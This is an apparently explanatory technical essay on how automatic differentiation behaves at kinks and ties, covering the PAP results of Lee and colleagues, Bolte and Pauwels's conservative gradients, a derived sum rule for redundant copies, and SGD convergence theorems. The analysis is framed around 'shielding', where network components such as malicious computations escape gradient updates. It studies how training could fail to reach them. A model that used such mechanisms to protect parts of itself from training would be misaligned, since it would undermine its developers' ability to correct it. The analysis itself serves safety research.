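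Splitting the slope evenly between tied arguments has a similar problem. The function min(x, |x|) also equals x, because the minimum picks x when x is negative and the two arguments are equal otherwise. At x = 5 they tie and both have slope 1, so AD returns 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which is correct. At x = 0 they tie again, but PyTorch takes the slope of |x| to be 0, so it returns 1/2 + 0 = 1/2. The arguments tie at every x ≥ 0 but the result is wrong only at x = 0, so a tie alone does not make AD wrong.

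In all these cases, AD differentiates the program rather than the function it computes. It cannot detect that the whole program computes x. PyTorch records the operations each time the program runs, so in the words of its documentation, "what you run is what you differentiate". Two programs that return the same value for every input can therefore have different computed gradients.

### Branches

An if-statement has the same effect, and gives the programmer full control over where it happens. Lee and colleagues use an example that amounts to this program:

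```
def f(w):
    if w == 1:
        return 1
    return w * w
```

The program computes w² for every w, so the true slope at w = 1 is 2. But its first branch returns a constant when w = 1, so AD gives a slope of 0 there, and gradient descent that starts at that point never moves. If the branch returned 1 + 7·(w − 1) instead, the value at w = 1 would still be 1, but AD would give a slope of 7. A programmer can use the same method to give any function any slope at a chosen point.

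PyTorch's `where` operation returns one of two values, depending on a condition. The condition gets no gradient, and the value that isn't returned gets a gradient of zero. As with an if-statement, ReLU's slope at zero therefore depends on whether the condition is `x > 0` or `x >= 0`.

AD can return different derivatives for the same function depending on whether the code uses `if` or `where`. One example is the function that returns √x for positive x and 0 otherwise. At x = 0, a program with an if-statement never runs the square root, and AD returns 0. With `where`, the program computes both branches, and the backward pass sends a gradient of 0 back to the square root. PyTorch divides that gradient by 2√x, which is also 0, so the result is NaN.

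A programmer can easily shield a component on purpose with a branch, such as an if-statement that tests for one exact weight. SGD can't add such a branch because it changes the network's parameters, not its code. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is more relevant to shielding because it uses only operations that ordinary networks already contain.

### Why measure zero is not a proof

All these errors occur at isolated points. Lee and colleagues refute three versions of the common argument that such errors don't matter because kinks have measure zero. A constant function that puts every input on ReLU's kink is a counterexample to one version. Lee and colleagues also show that letting AD use any number as the slope at a kink, as frameworks already do, doesn't repair the argument, because the chain rule can still fail at half of all inputs.

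Their counterexample uses two sets of points. The first, the thin set, is the Cantor set. It is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Its total length is zero. The second, the thick set, is built the same way, except that each cut is half as long as the corresponding cut in the thin set. These cuts remove a total length of 1/2, so the points that remain also have a total length of 1/2, although they contain no interval.

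Let f be the continuous function that stretches each gap in the thick set to twice its length, onto the matching gap in the thin set. The stretched gaps take up the whole length of 1, so f maps the thick set to a set of length zero. Therefore f has slope 0 at almost every point of the thick set.

Let g be the Cantor function, which increases from 0 to 1 entirely on the thin set. Then g(f(x)) increases entirely on the thick set. It rises by 1 over a total length of 1/2, and its slope is 2 at almost every point there.

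The chain rule multiplies the slope of g by the slope of f. On almost all of the thick set the slope of f is 0, so the product is 0 whatever slope AD uses for g, while the true slope is 2. A parameter that starts at a random point between 0 and 1 would get an incorrect slope of 0 half the time. f, g and the combined function are continuous, and each is differentiable at almost every point, so the measure-zero argument would not rule out widespread shielding in a network made of such functions.

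### Piecewise analytic functions

To exclude cases like this, Lee and colleagues use a stronger condition. An analytic function is one that has derivatives of every order and equals its own Taylor series near each point. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are examples. The paper considers functions that are "piecewise analytic under analytic partition", or PAP. A function is PAP if it meets two conditions:

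- **The pieces.** Its inputs divide into a finite or countable number of pieces, and a finite list of inequalities between analytic functions and zero describes each piece.
- **The formulas.** On each piece, the function equals some analytic formula, which also has to make sense a little beyond the edge of the piece.

ReLU is PAP, with the formula x on the piece x > 0 and the formula 0 on the piece x ≤ 0. PAP functions can have jumps, and rounding is one example. The Cantor function is not PAP, but Lee and colleagues know of no operation in practical use that isn't.

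One finds an intensional derivative of a PAP function by differentiating each piece's formula and using the result on that piece, including the edge. The division above gives ReLU a slope of 0 at zero. If the point zero is instead its own piece, with the formula c·x, ReLU(0) is still 0 but the slope there is c, for any c. A function can therefore have many intensional derivatives, depending on how one writes it down.

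Splitting the gradient evenly also fits this definition. For max(a, b), the line a = b can be a separate piece with the formula (a + b)/2. This formula gives the correct value on the line, and its slopes in a and b are both 1/2.

A PAP function has an intensional derivative at every input, and intensional derivatives obey the chain rule. If f and g are PAP, so is g(f(x)), and multiplying an intensional derivative of g at f(x) by one of f at x gives an intensional derivative of the composition. An if-statement that chooses between two PAP functions by testing whether a third is positive also defines a PAP function. So if the derivative rule for every operation is an intensional derivative, and the framework applies the chain rule correctly, AD computes an intensional derivative of the whole program.

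The derivative AD returns agrees with the true derivative almost everywhere. Inside a piece, the function and its formula are the same at all nearby points, so they have the same derivative. They can disagree only at an edge, where one of the analytic functions that describe the pieces equals zero. An analytic function on a connected region is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A countable union of such sets also has measure zero, and AD is correct at every other input.

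The proof also explains why AD gives the wrong answer for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at x = 0. Each ReLU uses the formula 0 when its input is zero or less, so their difference has three pieces: x > 0 with the formula x, x < 0 with the formula x, and the single point x = 0 with the formula 0 − 0. AD correctly differentiates the formula used at x = 0, but that formula matches the function only at that point.

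The result requires the rule for every operation to be an intensional derivative, and a rule that gives the square root an infinite slope at zero is not one. Differentiating sqrt(0·x) can therefore give NaN at every x, whereas if the condition held, errors could occur only on a set of measure zero. Lee and colleagues point out that a slope of 0 at that point would satisfy the condition and fix the example.

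The theorem does not cover exact copies, because they start on a tie set. Bolte and Pauwels proved a similar result using conservative gradients, which are generalized derivatives that also limit what AD can return as parameters move along a tie set.

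## Conservative gradients and the sum rule for tied components

Copies that start out equal may stay on their tie line throughout training. AD could be wrong at every point on that line and still be correct almost everywhere, so the question for these copies is whether the computed slopes are right for movement along the line. Bolte and Pauwels (2020) developed a theory of derivatives based on movement along paths in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*.

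### Derivatives defined by paths

In ordinary calculus, integrating a function's slope between two points gives the difference between its values there. Bolte and Pauwels use this fact as a definition. Let the parameters move along a path γ(t), where t is time. The path can have corners, but it must be absolutely continuous, which means that it has a velocity γ′(t) at almost every time and that integrating this velocity gives the change in position.

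A conservative gradient of a function f assigns a set of vectors D(x) to every point x. For every such path and almost every time t, it satisfies

d/dt f(γ(t)) = v · γ′(t) for every v in D(γ(t)).

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The dot product of any vector in the set with the velocity is the true rate at which f changes along the path.

Three technical conditions apply. The function must be locally Lipschitz, which means that near any point, the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The sets D(x) must stay bounded near every point. They must also include limits, so if a sequence of points approaches x and vectors from their sets approach v, then v belongs to D(x).

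Bolte and Pauwels call D a conservative field, a term from physics. Gravity is conservative because it does no net work on an object that travels around a closed loop. Similarly, the rates v · γ′(t) add up to zero around any loop, because f returns to its starting value.

At a single point on the number line, the definition allows a conservative gradient to take almost any value. One conservative gradient of ReLU has D(0) = {0, 1, 7}, although 7 is not a sensible slope for ReLU anywhere. A path that crosses zero at a nonzero speed is there only for an instant. If a path spends longer at zero, its velocity there is 0 at almost every time, and 7 × 0 is the correct rate of change. For the same reason, a branch that tests for w = 1 can give w² any slope at that point.

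A line in the plane is different because a path can move along it. The definition of a conservative gradient therefore limits the slopes that AD can return for tied copies.

### Why the Clarke subdifferential is not enough

The Clarke subdifferential is an older and more standard generalized derivative. At a kink, it contains the limits of the true gradients at nearby points and all averages of those limits. For a convex function such as ReLU, its elements are the subgradients. If a function has a continuous gradient, the set contains only that gradient.

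Frameworks usually take the slope of each operation from that operation's Clarke subdifferential, but the chain rule can combine these slopes into a value outside the Clarke subdifferential of the whole program. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), each ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1 at x = 0, so the chain rule can give any derivative from 0 to 2. The program computes x, whose Clarke subdifferential is {1}, but PyTorch returns 0.

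The same thing happens when the function itself has a kink. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) gives the example ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1/2 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so the Clarke subdifferential at zero is [1/2, 1]. AD returns 0, which is outside this interval, if ReLU's slope at zero is set to 0.

Unlike a Clarke subdifferential, the set of possible results may not include the averages of its members. For |max(a, b)| at a = b = 0, Bolte and Pauwels multiply every slope from −1 to 1 for the absolute value by every pair (p, 1 − p) for the maximum, where p is between 0 and 1. The products include (1, 0) and (0, −1) but not their average, (0.5, −0.5), because the two entries of a product never have opposite signs.

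A larger generalized derivative would not solve the problem if it depended only on the function. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* shows this with the program

zero(x) = ReLU(−x) + x − ReLU(x),

which returns 0 for every x but has a computed slope of 1 at x = 0 in TensorFlow. Adding r · zero(x − s) to any program leaves its output unchanged but shifts its computed slope at x = s by r. A generalized derivative that covered all these programs would have to contain every number at every point.

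A function can have many conservative gradients, so different programs that compute it can each have their own. All of them equal the ordinary gradient almost everywhere, and the convex hull of each contains the Clarke subdifferential.

### Why the chain rule works along paths

Suppose an inner function F turns the parameters into intermediate values, and an outer function g turns those values into the loss. Bolte and Pauwels prove that conservative gradients of F and g combine by the chain rule:

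1. As the parameters move along a path γ, the intermediate values F(γ(t)) also move along an absolutely continuous path, because F is locally Lipschitz.
2. At almost every time, any conservative gradient of F gives the correct velocity of the intermediate values.
3. At almost every time, any conservative gradient of g gives the correct rate of change of the loss along the path of the intermediate values.
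4. The times at which step 2 or step 3 fails have total length zero. At all other times, the product of the two gradients gives the correct rate of change of the loss.

In the Cantor set example, the chain rule failed because the inner function squeezed a thick set of inputs into a thin one. That cannot happen here, because the exceptions for both functions are moments on the same clock. (The Cantor function itself is not locally Lipschitz, so it has no conservative gradient.)

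AD applies this chain rule to every operation in a program. If the rule for each operation returns an element of a conservative gradient of that operation, AD returns an element of a conservative gradient of the whole program. This also holds for the average loss over a batch. The rules for ReLU, absolute value, maximum, minimum, median and clamp all meet the condition, whether they split the slope at a tie or give it all to one input. The square root fails the condition at zero, where its slope is infinite, and rounding fails it because rounding is discontinuous.

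*A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* proves a similar result for programs with branches, as long as the function they compute is continuous. At any point, the conservative gradient contains the slopes of all the formulas that give the right value there, together with their averages. For the program that returns 1 if w = 1 and w² otherwise, both formulas give 1 at w = 1, with slopes 0 and 2, so the conservative gradient there is [0, 2].

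Traoré (2026), in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, extends this to any continuous function made of finitely many smooth formulas, however irregular the regions in which they apply. The proof also gives a simple reason why AD's choice of formula doesn't matter along a path. Suppose a path runs along a boundary where two formulas agree, so the difference between their values, w(t), is 0 at all these times. Only countably many of these zeros can be isolated. Every other zero has further zeros arbitrarily close to it, so if w has a slope there, the slope is 0. The two formulas therefore change at the same rate at almost every such time, and AD can differentiate either one.

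### What "definable" means

The path property alone allows exceptions at a negligible set of times, which could still be infinite. Getting a finite number of exceptions requires the functions to be definable. Definability, a term from mathematical logic, excludes functions that oscillate or break into pieces endlessly.

The simplest definable functions are the semialgebraic ones, whose graphs can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". For example, the graph of ReLU consists of the points (x, y) where y = 0 and x ≤ 0, or y = x and x > 0. The squared error of a ReLU network is also semialgebraic. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so a semialgebraic set on the number line consists of finitely many points and intervals.

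Larger families of functions can have the same property. A function is definable if its graph belongs to a suitable family of sets. The family must include the semialgebraic sets and be closed under operations such as unions, intersections and projections, and its subsets of the number line must all be finite unions of points and intervals. The exponential function is definable in one such family, as are the logistic function, the hyperbolic tangent and the cross-entropy loss. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in GPT models, needs a larger family. The sine function is not definable on the whole number line, because it is zero at infinitely many separate points, but it is definable on a bounded interval.

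Bareilles and colleagues estimate that around 89% of the 400 activation functions in a survey are definable. Another 5% involve fractional derivatives, and it is less clear whether they are definable. The remaining 6% use sine or cosine without limits on the input. A combination of definable functions is also definable if they all come from the same family, as the common activation and loss functions do.

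A definable set of measure zero on the number line contains no intervals, so it consists of finitely many points. For definable programs, "almost every t" therefore means "all but finitely many t".

### Errors perpendicular to the tie set

For a definable function, one can divide the parameter space into finitely many smooth pieces, such as open regions, surfaces, curves and single points, with the function smooth along each piece. Bolte and Pauwels prove that, given a definable conservative gradient D of the function, one can choose the pieces so that all vectors in D(x) have the same component along the piece containing x. This component is the function's true gradient along that piece.

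*On convergence rates of subgradient descent on semialgebraic functions* (Chzhen and Schechtman, 2026) illustrates the hidden smoothness with the function (|x| − |y|)². The function has a kink along most of the x-axis, but on the axis it equals x², which is smooth. At the point (3, 0), the slope in x is 6. The slope in y is −6 from above the axis and 6 from below, so the derivative in y does not exist. Different choices for the derivative of |y| at zero give different slopes in y, but they all give 6 in x.

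*The structure of conservative gradient fields* (Lewis and Tian, 2021) describes all the possible errors in the semialgebraic case. Every vector in a conservative gradient is the sum of a vector from the Clarke subdifferential and a vector perpendicular to the piece. Conversely, any choice of such sums is a conservative gradient if it is semialgebraic and meets the technical conditions on bounds and limits.

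The size of the error that AD can make therefore depends on the piece:

- **In an open region**, no direction is perpendicular to the piece, so AD returns the true gradient.
- **On the tie line a = b**, the perpendicular direction is (1, −1). AD can add some amount to the slope for a only if it subtracts the same amount from the slope for b.
- **At a single point**, every direction is perpendicular, so AD can return any vector.

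The tie line may itself contain a few single-point pieces. For example, (a + b)/2 is also the output of the program

ReLU((a + b)/2) − ReLU(−(a + b)/2).

The true slope for each copy is 1/2 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 0 for both copies on the line a + b = 0. This line crosses the tie line at a = b = 0.

### The sum rule

The papers on conservative gradients do not discuss redundant copies. The rule below is this text's own application of Bolte and Pauwels's definition.

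Let C(a, b) be a locally Lipschitz, definable function that the rest of the network computes from the outputs of two copies. Let p(t) and q(t) be the slopes that AD returns for a and b when both equal t, and let g(t) = C(t, t). When the copies move together along the path (t, t), their velocity is (1, 1), and the definition gives

**p(t) + q(t) = g′(t) for almost every t.**

If the framework's rules are also definable, this holds for all but finitely many t.

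This is the equation from leogao's proof, with computed slopes instead of true partial derivatives. It doesn't require C to be differentiable where the copies agree, so it covers the maximum, the minimum and ReLU networks. It also leads to the same conclusion, that if AD returned zero for both copies at every shared value, that value would have no influence on the output.

The rule can also be derived by feeding a single parameter t into both copies. AD adds the slopes along the two routes, so it returns p(t) + q(t). By the theorem of Lee and colleagues, AD is correct for this one-input program at almost every t, which gives the same equation. The path-based definition is more general because it covers every path, including those on which the copies do not stay equal.

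AD can therefore change how the slope is divided between the two copies, but the two parts must still sum to g′(t). If g′(t) = 1, the computed slopes could be (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0) or (5, −4), but not (0, 0). At least one copy receives a slope at least half as large as g′(t) in magnitude, though the other may receive zero on that step.

For three copies, the slopes also satisfy p(t) + q(t) + r(t) = g′(t). PyTorch's slopes for the median follow this rule, but the median's true partial derivatives do not, because all three are zero at a tie while g′(t) = 1. A framework that returned the true partial derivatives would not be using a conservative gradient, and three copies could be shielded at every value they share.

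Suppose two copies of a component have parameter vectors θ₁ and θ₂, and let G(θ) be the loss when both equal θ and the rest of the network stays fixed. For almost every θ, the gradients AD computes for the two copies add up to the gradient of G. If that gradient is (−6, 2), AD might return (−3, 1) for each copy, or (−6, 0) for one and (0, 2) for the other. In the definable case, the exceptions lie within finitely many smooth surfaces of lower dimension than θ. If training stays on one of these surfaces, the sum still gives the correct rate of change of G along the surface, but may give the wrong rate in directions that leave it.

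The copies u·x and v²·x from the earlier example are tied along the curved path (t², t), which has velocity (2t, 1). The rule becomes 2t·p + q = g′(t), where p and q are the slopes for u and v. At t = 1, AD can reduce the slope for u by 1 if it increases the slope for v by 2. The same method works for two pieces that are not copies, such as Ofer's pair of malicious computations. If changing them along some path would change the loss, AD must return a nonzero slope for at least one of them somewhere on that path.

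A programmer can create an exception to the sum rule with a branch that returns a constant when both copies equal 1. Each such branch covers one value of t, so a program with finitely many of them can cover only finitely many values. A branch that applies to an interval of the tie line must return g(t) at every point there, so its formula has the correct slope along the line.

The rule doesn't apply if C contains a rounding step, because g then changes only by jumps. The rule also doesn't apply to operations with a deliberately false derivative, such as a stop-gradient, which passes a value on unchanged but returns a derivative of zero.

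### Three training runs

The sum rule limits the slopes at a single tie, but over many steps the copies can separate and meet again. In the examples below, the outputs a, b and c are themselves the parameters, and all start at 1. The loss is C²/2, so its slope in C is C, and the learning rate is 0.1. A single parameter with C = a would fall by a tenth at each step, to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on.

**A copy that receives all the credit but has no influence.** Consider the program

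C = b + ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a).

The difference between the two ReLUs is a − b, so C equals a, and its true slopes with respect to a and b are (1, 0). At a tie, both ReLUs are at their kink. If AD assigns them a slope of 0 there, it returns (0, 1). The error, (−1, 1), is perpendicular to the tie line, so the slopes still sum to 1, the correct total.

| Steps taken | a | b | C | Computed slope of C in a | Computed slope of C in b |
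|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |

The first step lowers only b, to 0.9, and makes no immediate progress. But it breaks the tie, so on the second step AD returns the true slopes and a falls to 0.9 as well. The copies are then tied again, so a receives a slope of zero on every other step. This halves the speed of training but doesn't stop it.

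This depends on b being trainable. If b is fixed at 1, the tie never breaks and a stays at 1. The sum rule still holds, but all the credit goes to b, which SGD does not update. Since only a is trainable, a = 1 is a single exceptional point, like x = 0 in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The split also depends on the slope s that the framework uses for ReLU at zero. AD returns 2s for a and 1 − 2s for b, which sum to 1 for every s. With s = 1/2, this gives the correct (1, 0), and with s = 1 it gives (2, −1).

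Let C = max(a, b). If the framework splits the slope evenly, both parameters fall from 1 to 0.95 on the first step and stay tied. The run is the same as for the average (a + b)/2, a smooth function with the same two slopes. If the framework gives the whole slope to a, then a falls to 0.9 while b and the maximum stay at 1. On the second step b is larger, so it receives the slope and also falls to 0.9. After two steps the maximum is 0.9025 with even splitting and 0.9 when one parameter receives the whole slope at each step.

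With one-index selection, the result depends on whether training raises or lowers the output. If the target were 2 instead of 0, a would rise to 1.1 on the first step and exceed b. It would then receive the slope at every later step, and b would stay at 1. Small changes to b would no longer affect the output, so its zero slope would be correct.

**The median.** With even splitting, each of the three copies receives a third of the slope, and all three fall by a thirtieth at each step. With one-index selection, one copy can stay at its starting value of 1. Suppose a receives the first slope and falls to 0.9. The median is still 1, so one of the other two copies, say b, receives the next slope and also falls to 0.9. The median is now 0.9, and from here on a and b take turns receiving the slope while c stays at 1.

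As in the earlier example with three weights, c has no influence on the output whenever a and b are equal. Between these steps, a and b differ slightly. For example, after three steps the values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so reducing c below 0.9 would lower the median, but by at most 0.09.

The copy can regain its influence if the target changes. Suppose training now has to raise the median to 2. One of the lower copies rises until it passes c, which makes c the median. Then c affects the output again and receives the whole slope.

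After 20 steps, the runs with a target of 0 give these results:

| Program | Rule at a tie | Output | Copy left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parameter | no tie | 0.122 | none |
| b + ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a) | ReLU slope of 0 | 0.349 | none |
| max(a, b) | even split | 0.358 | none |
| max(a, b) | one index | 0.349 | none |
| median(a, b, c) | even split | 0.508 | none |
| median(a, b, c) | one index | 0.349 | one at 1 |
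| median built from maxima and minima | even split | 0.363 | one at 0.975 |

In the last run, the first slopes are 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, so a and b fall to 0.9625 but c falls only to 0.975. Now a and b, which are still equal, determine the median, and c receives no further gradient. Splitting the gradient evenly within each operation therefore doesn't guarantee that all the copies stay equal.

Redundancy slows training in every case, and more copies can slow it further. If n copies share the slope evenly, each one moves at 1/n of the speed of a single parameter. Averaging n separate parameters slows training by the same amount, so this protection doesn't come from the kinks.

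## What convergence theorems promise, and what they leave out

AD can be correct at almost every input and still stop a training run in the wrong place. In the example from Lee and colleagues, a program computes w² but has a branch that makes the computed slope 0 at w = 1, so gradient descent started there never reaches the minimum at w = 0.

Some other starts lead to the same point. With a learning rate of 0.25, each step halves w, so a run that starts at 2 reaches 1 on its first step and stays there. Runs from 4, 8, 16 and so on also end at 1. But these starts form a countable set, so a random start from a continuous distribution misses all of them with probability one.

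Lee and colleagues conjecture that, for a wide class of functions, gradient descent from a random start converges to Clarke critical points, where the Clarke subdifferential contains zero. For a smooth function, these are the points with zero gradient. Every local minimum is Clarke critical, but so are some other points. For example, the maximum of −|x| at zero is Clarke critical because the slopes on either side are 1 and −1, which average to 0.

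### Descent with Clarke subgradients

Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, proved a convergence theorem that covers most nonsmooth networks. It applies to SGD with an element of the Clarke subdifferential in place of the gradient. The loss must be locally Lipschitz and definable, as it is for networks built from ReLUs, exponentials, logarithms and squares. The parameters must stay bounded. The noise in each step must average to zero, and its variance must stay bounded as long as the parameters do. The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

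Under these conditions, with probability one, the loss converges and every limit point of the parameters is Clarke critical. A limit point is one that the parameters approach arbitrarily closely, infinitely often.

The proof compares SGD with a continuous flow in which the parameters always move against a Clarke subgradient. SGD follows such a flow more closely as the steps shrink. The noise eventually has no effect because the squared step sizes have a finite sum. The step sizes themselves have an infinite sum, so the run can still travel any distance. Along the flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the shortest Clarke subgradient, which is positive at any noncritical point. If the parameters kept returning to a noncritical point, the flow would carry the loss below its limiting value, a contradiction.

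The theorem doesn't settle the question for AD, because AD sometimes returns a vector outside the Clarke subdifferential.

### Artificial critical points

*A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* uses the term "artificial critical point" for a point where AD returns a zero gradient but that is not Clarke critical. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has one at x = 0, although the function it computes has no critical points.

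The same problem can occur when every individual slope is a valid Clarke subgradient. *Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions* (Bianchi, Hachem and Schechtman, 2020) gives a case with two training examples, whose losses amount to 2·ReLU(x) and −2·ReLU(−x) and average to x. At x = 0, both losses have a kink, with slope 0 on one side and 2 on the other, so 0 is a valid subgradient for both. SGD that uses 0 there never leaves x = 0, whichever example it draws.

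Bolte and Pauwels proved a convergence theorem for SGD that uses the output of AD. Conservative gradients give the right rate of change at almost every point of a path, so SGD can still be compared with a continuous flow. The conclusion is weaker, though, because the limit points are only guaranteed to be critical for the conservative gradient, which allows artificial critical points as well as Clarke critical ones.

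### Why random starts avoid them

*A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* adds a second result that excludes artificial critical points for almost every run. The step sizes follow a fixed schedule multiplied by a constant c between 0 and 1. The schedule must shrink faster than 1/log k, where k is the number of steps so far, but the steps must still add up to infinity, or the run could stop anywhere. If training stays bounded for every c and every starting point in some open region, then for almost every such c and starting point, all limit points are Clarke critical with probability one.

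This covers continuous functions made of finitely many pieces, each with a formula built from arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. Traoré extends it to other smooth formulas and less regular pieces if the boundaries between the pieces have measure zero, as they do in ReLU networks.

Bianchi and colleagues study a constant learning rate, which is closer to how people train networks. Their argument goes step by step:

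1. Draw the start from a continuous distribution. With probability one, it misses the measure-zero set where AD could be wrong.
2. The first step therefore uses the true gradient.
3. For almost every learning rate, this step cannot squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero. The new position therefore also has a continuous distribution.
4. The same reasoning applies to the second step, the third step, and so on.

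Step 3 fails for some learning rates. For the loss x²/2, a learning rate of 1 takes every starting point to exactly 0 in one step. This is harmless because 0 is the minimum, but a harmful case is easy to build. Let the loss be |x| up to x = 2 and (x − 1)²/2 + 3/2 beyond it. With a learning rate of 1, every run that starts above 2 lands on exactly 1 after one step. If the program has a branch that makes the computed slope 0 at x = 1, all these runs stop there, although the minimum is at 0. At any other learning rate, only countably many starting points lead to 1.

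Such learning rates are rare because, near a point where the loss is smooth, a step can flatten a region only if 1 divided by the learning rate equals one of the loss's principal curvatures there. A network with P parameters has at most P principal curvatures at each point, so for almost every learning rate, this equality fails at almost every point.

If all the parameters start at random and the learning rate is not one of the exceptions, then with probability one the computed gradient is the true gradient at every step of the run. Two frameworks that use different slopes for ReLU at zero would produce the same sequence of parameters. In exact arithmetic, the probability that an AD error shields a component in such a run is therefore zero.

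With a constant learning rate, the parameters usually keep fluctuating instead of converging. Bianchi and colleagues prove that, for small learning rates, the parameters eventually stay near Clarke critical points with high probability. The result requires either a condition that keeps the parameters from diverging or a rule that moves them back into a bounded region after each step.

### Starting at exactly zero

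These results require all the parameters to be initialized randomly. Many networks start with their biases at exactly zero, and some start with whole layers at zero. If even one weight starts at zero and all the others are random, the starting point lies in a set of measure zero, so the theorems do not apply.

Suppose a weight w enters a network only through ReLU(w) − ReLU(−w) and starts at 0. AD then returns a derivative of 0 for w on every training example, whatever the values of the other parameters, so w stays at 0 for the entire run. Random batches therefore don't move it. Momentum adds part of the previous steps, which were also 0, and weight decay shrinks w in proportion to its size, which leaves 0 unchanged.

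Most zero-initialised parameters are not in this position. If the network computes w·x without a ReLU around w, the product has no kink at w = 0. A bias b inside ReLU(u·x + b) starts at a kink only for examples where u·x is also zero, such as an entirely black image, and gradients from other images can still change b.

Starting a whole ReLU layer at zero is more dangerous. For example, if the prediction is ReLU(w₁) − ReLU(w₂) and both weights start at 0, the computed slopes are both 0 and training never begins. With a target of 1, setting w₁ = 1 would reduce the squared error from 1 to 0. The previous example was similar, but here the two weights can move separately, so both can be negative at once. When both are slightly negative, the true gradient is zero, so the starting point is Clarke critical and the theorems allow a run to end there.

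Exact copies also start in a set of measure zero, but the random-start result can still be useful for them. If AD always splits the slope evenly between two copies, they stay equal, and their shared value θ follows SGD on the loss G(θ) at half the learning rate. Bianchi and colleagues' argument then applies to θ instead of the full parameter vector. If θ starts at random, then for almost every learning rate, AD gives the correct gradient of G at every step with probability one.

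### Convergence without movement

These theorems describe where the whole parameter vector can end up, but they don't guarantee that every component of a network moves. If a component's gradient is zero from the first step, the conditions for a critical point that apply to that component are already met.

For example, let the loss be min(c, 1)² + (r − 1)², with c = 5 and r = 0. The first term depends on c only when c is below 1, so its slope at c = 5 is correctly zero. SGD takes r to 1 and leaves c at 5, and the loss falls from 2 to 1. The final point is Clarke critical and even a local minimum, but setting c to 0 would reduce the loss to 0. The component c contributes a value of 1 throughout training. This run is not exceptional, because every start with c above 1 has the same result.

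The theorems can also fail to apply because the parameters don't stay bounded. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (Schechtman and Schreuder, 2025) studies ReLU networks without biases that sort inputs into two classes. Once such a network classifies all its training data correctly, multiplying every weight by the same number above 1 always lowers the usual losses. The loss can approach zero only if the weights grow without limit.

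Schechtman and Schreuder therefore look at the direction of the weight vector, which is the vector divided by its length. They assume that the network already classifies all the data correctly, by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero relative to the size of the weights. For SGD with a constant learning rate and gradients from backpropagation, they prove that the direction converges to the set of critical points of this relative margin.

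This result, too, is about the vector as a whole. If a component's weights kept a length of 1 while the full vector grew to a length of 1,000, the component would make up a thousandth of the direction. As the full vector kept growing, this share would approach zero, and we could not tell from the limiting direction whether the component had ever moved.

Most of these results also don't cover how long convergence takes. Chzhen and Schechtman give the first convergence rates for this kind of descent on semialgebraic functions, and their results also hold for conservative gradients. They divide the parameter space into smooth pieces and measure progress by the slope of the loss along a nearby piece. On a tie line, this is the slope along the line. A low value shows that moving the copies together would barely reduce the loss, but moving them apart might still reduce it. If a piece is a single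 point, there is no direction along it, so the slope is automatically zero. The paper has an appendix on how to avoid such spurious points.

### Stuck at a point that is not a minimum

Even when every parameter receives a correct, nonzero gradient, SGD can converge to a point with lower losses right next to it. In October 2026, Li and Hu (2026), in *Stochastic Subgradient Descent at Sharply Repulsive Points*, gave an explicit example with two parameters:

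f(x, y) = √(x² + y²) − min(x, y) − 2·max(0, −x − y)

The origin is not a minimum of this function, since moving from it towards (−1, −1) lowers f by about 1.12 per unit of distance. SGD can still converge to the origin because it never samples the function in that direction.

Suppose the run starts at (0.01, 0), where the gradient is (1, −1). With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step goes to (0, 0.01), where the gradient is the opposite, (−1, 1). The second step has a learning rate of 1/101 and goes to about (0.0099, 0.0001), almost back to the start. The parameters keep jumping between the two axes, but their distance from the origin stays close to the current learning rate and so shrinks to zero with it. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the run would alternate between (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) forever.

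Li and Hu prove that this pattern persists under small disturbances. The run can start anywhere within 0.00125 of (0.01, 0), each step can include random noise of length up to 0.005 (the gradient's length is about 1.4), and the function can have a small slope added to it. With learning rates of 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on, the run converges to the origin with probability one. After a million steps it is within about 0.0000012 of the origin.

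AD returns the true gradient at every step on this path, because the square root, the minimum and the maximum are all away from their nonsmooth points. The parameters are not shielded, since they move at every step, but they make no lasting progress.

The function f has no lowest value, so Li and Hu add a steep penalty beyond a distance of 0.1 from the origin. The penalty doesn't affect the run, which stays well inside that distance. The new function has a minimum of about −0.11, while its value at the origin is 0.

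The theorem of Davis and colleagues still holds here, because the origin is Clarke critical. The gradients (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both occur arbitrarily close to the origin, and their average is zero. No individual gradient near the origin is close to zero, so the Clarke subdifferential contains zero only because it includes averages.

### When the continuous flow escapes

*Nonminimizing Attraction of Stochastic Subgradient Methods on Semialgebraic Functions* (Li, November 2026) shows that studying the continuous flow does not rule out such cases, even though SGD with shrinking steps follows the flow closely. The paper constructs a two-parameter function on which SGD converges to the origin while the flow from the same start escapes and reaches a local minimum. In Li and Hu's example, by contrast, the flow itself can reach the origin and stay there.

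Li begins with a function whose gradient is constant along every ray from the origin. If the position is divided by the current learning rate, the run approximately repeats a cycle of four points:

(1, 0) → (0, 1) → (−1, 0) → (0, −1) → (1, 0)

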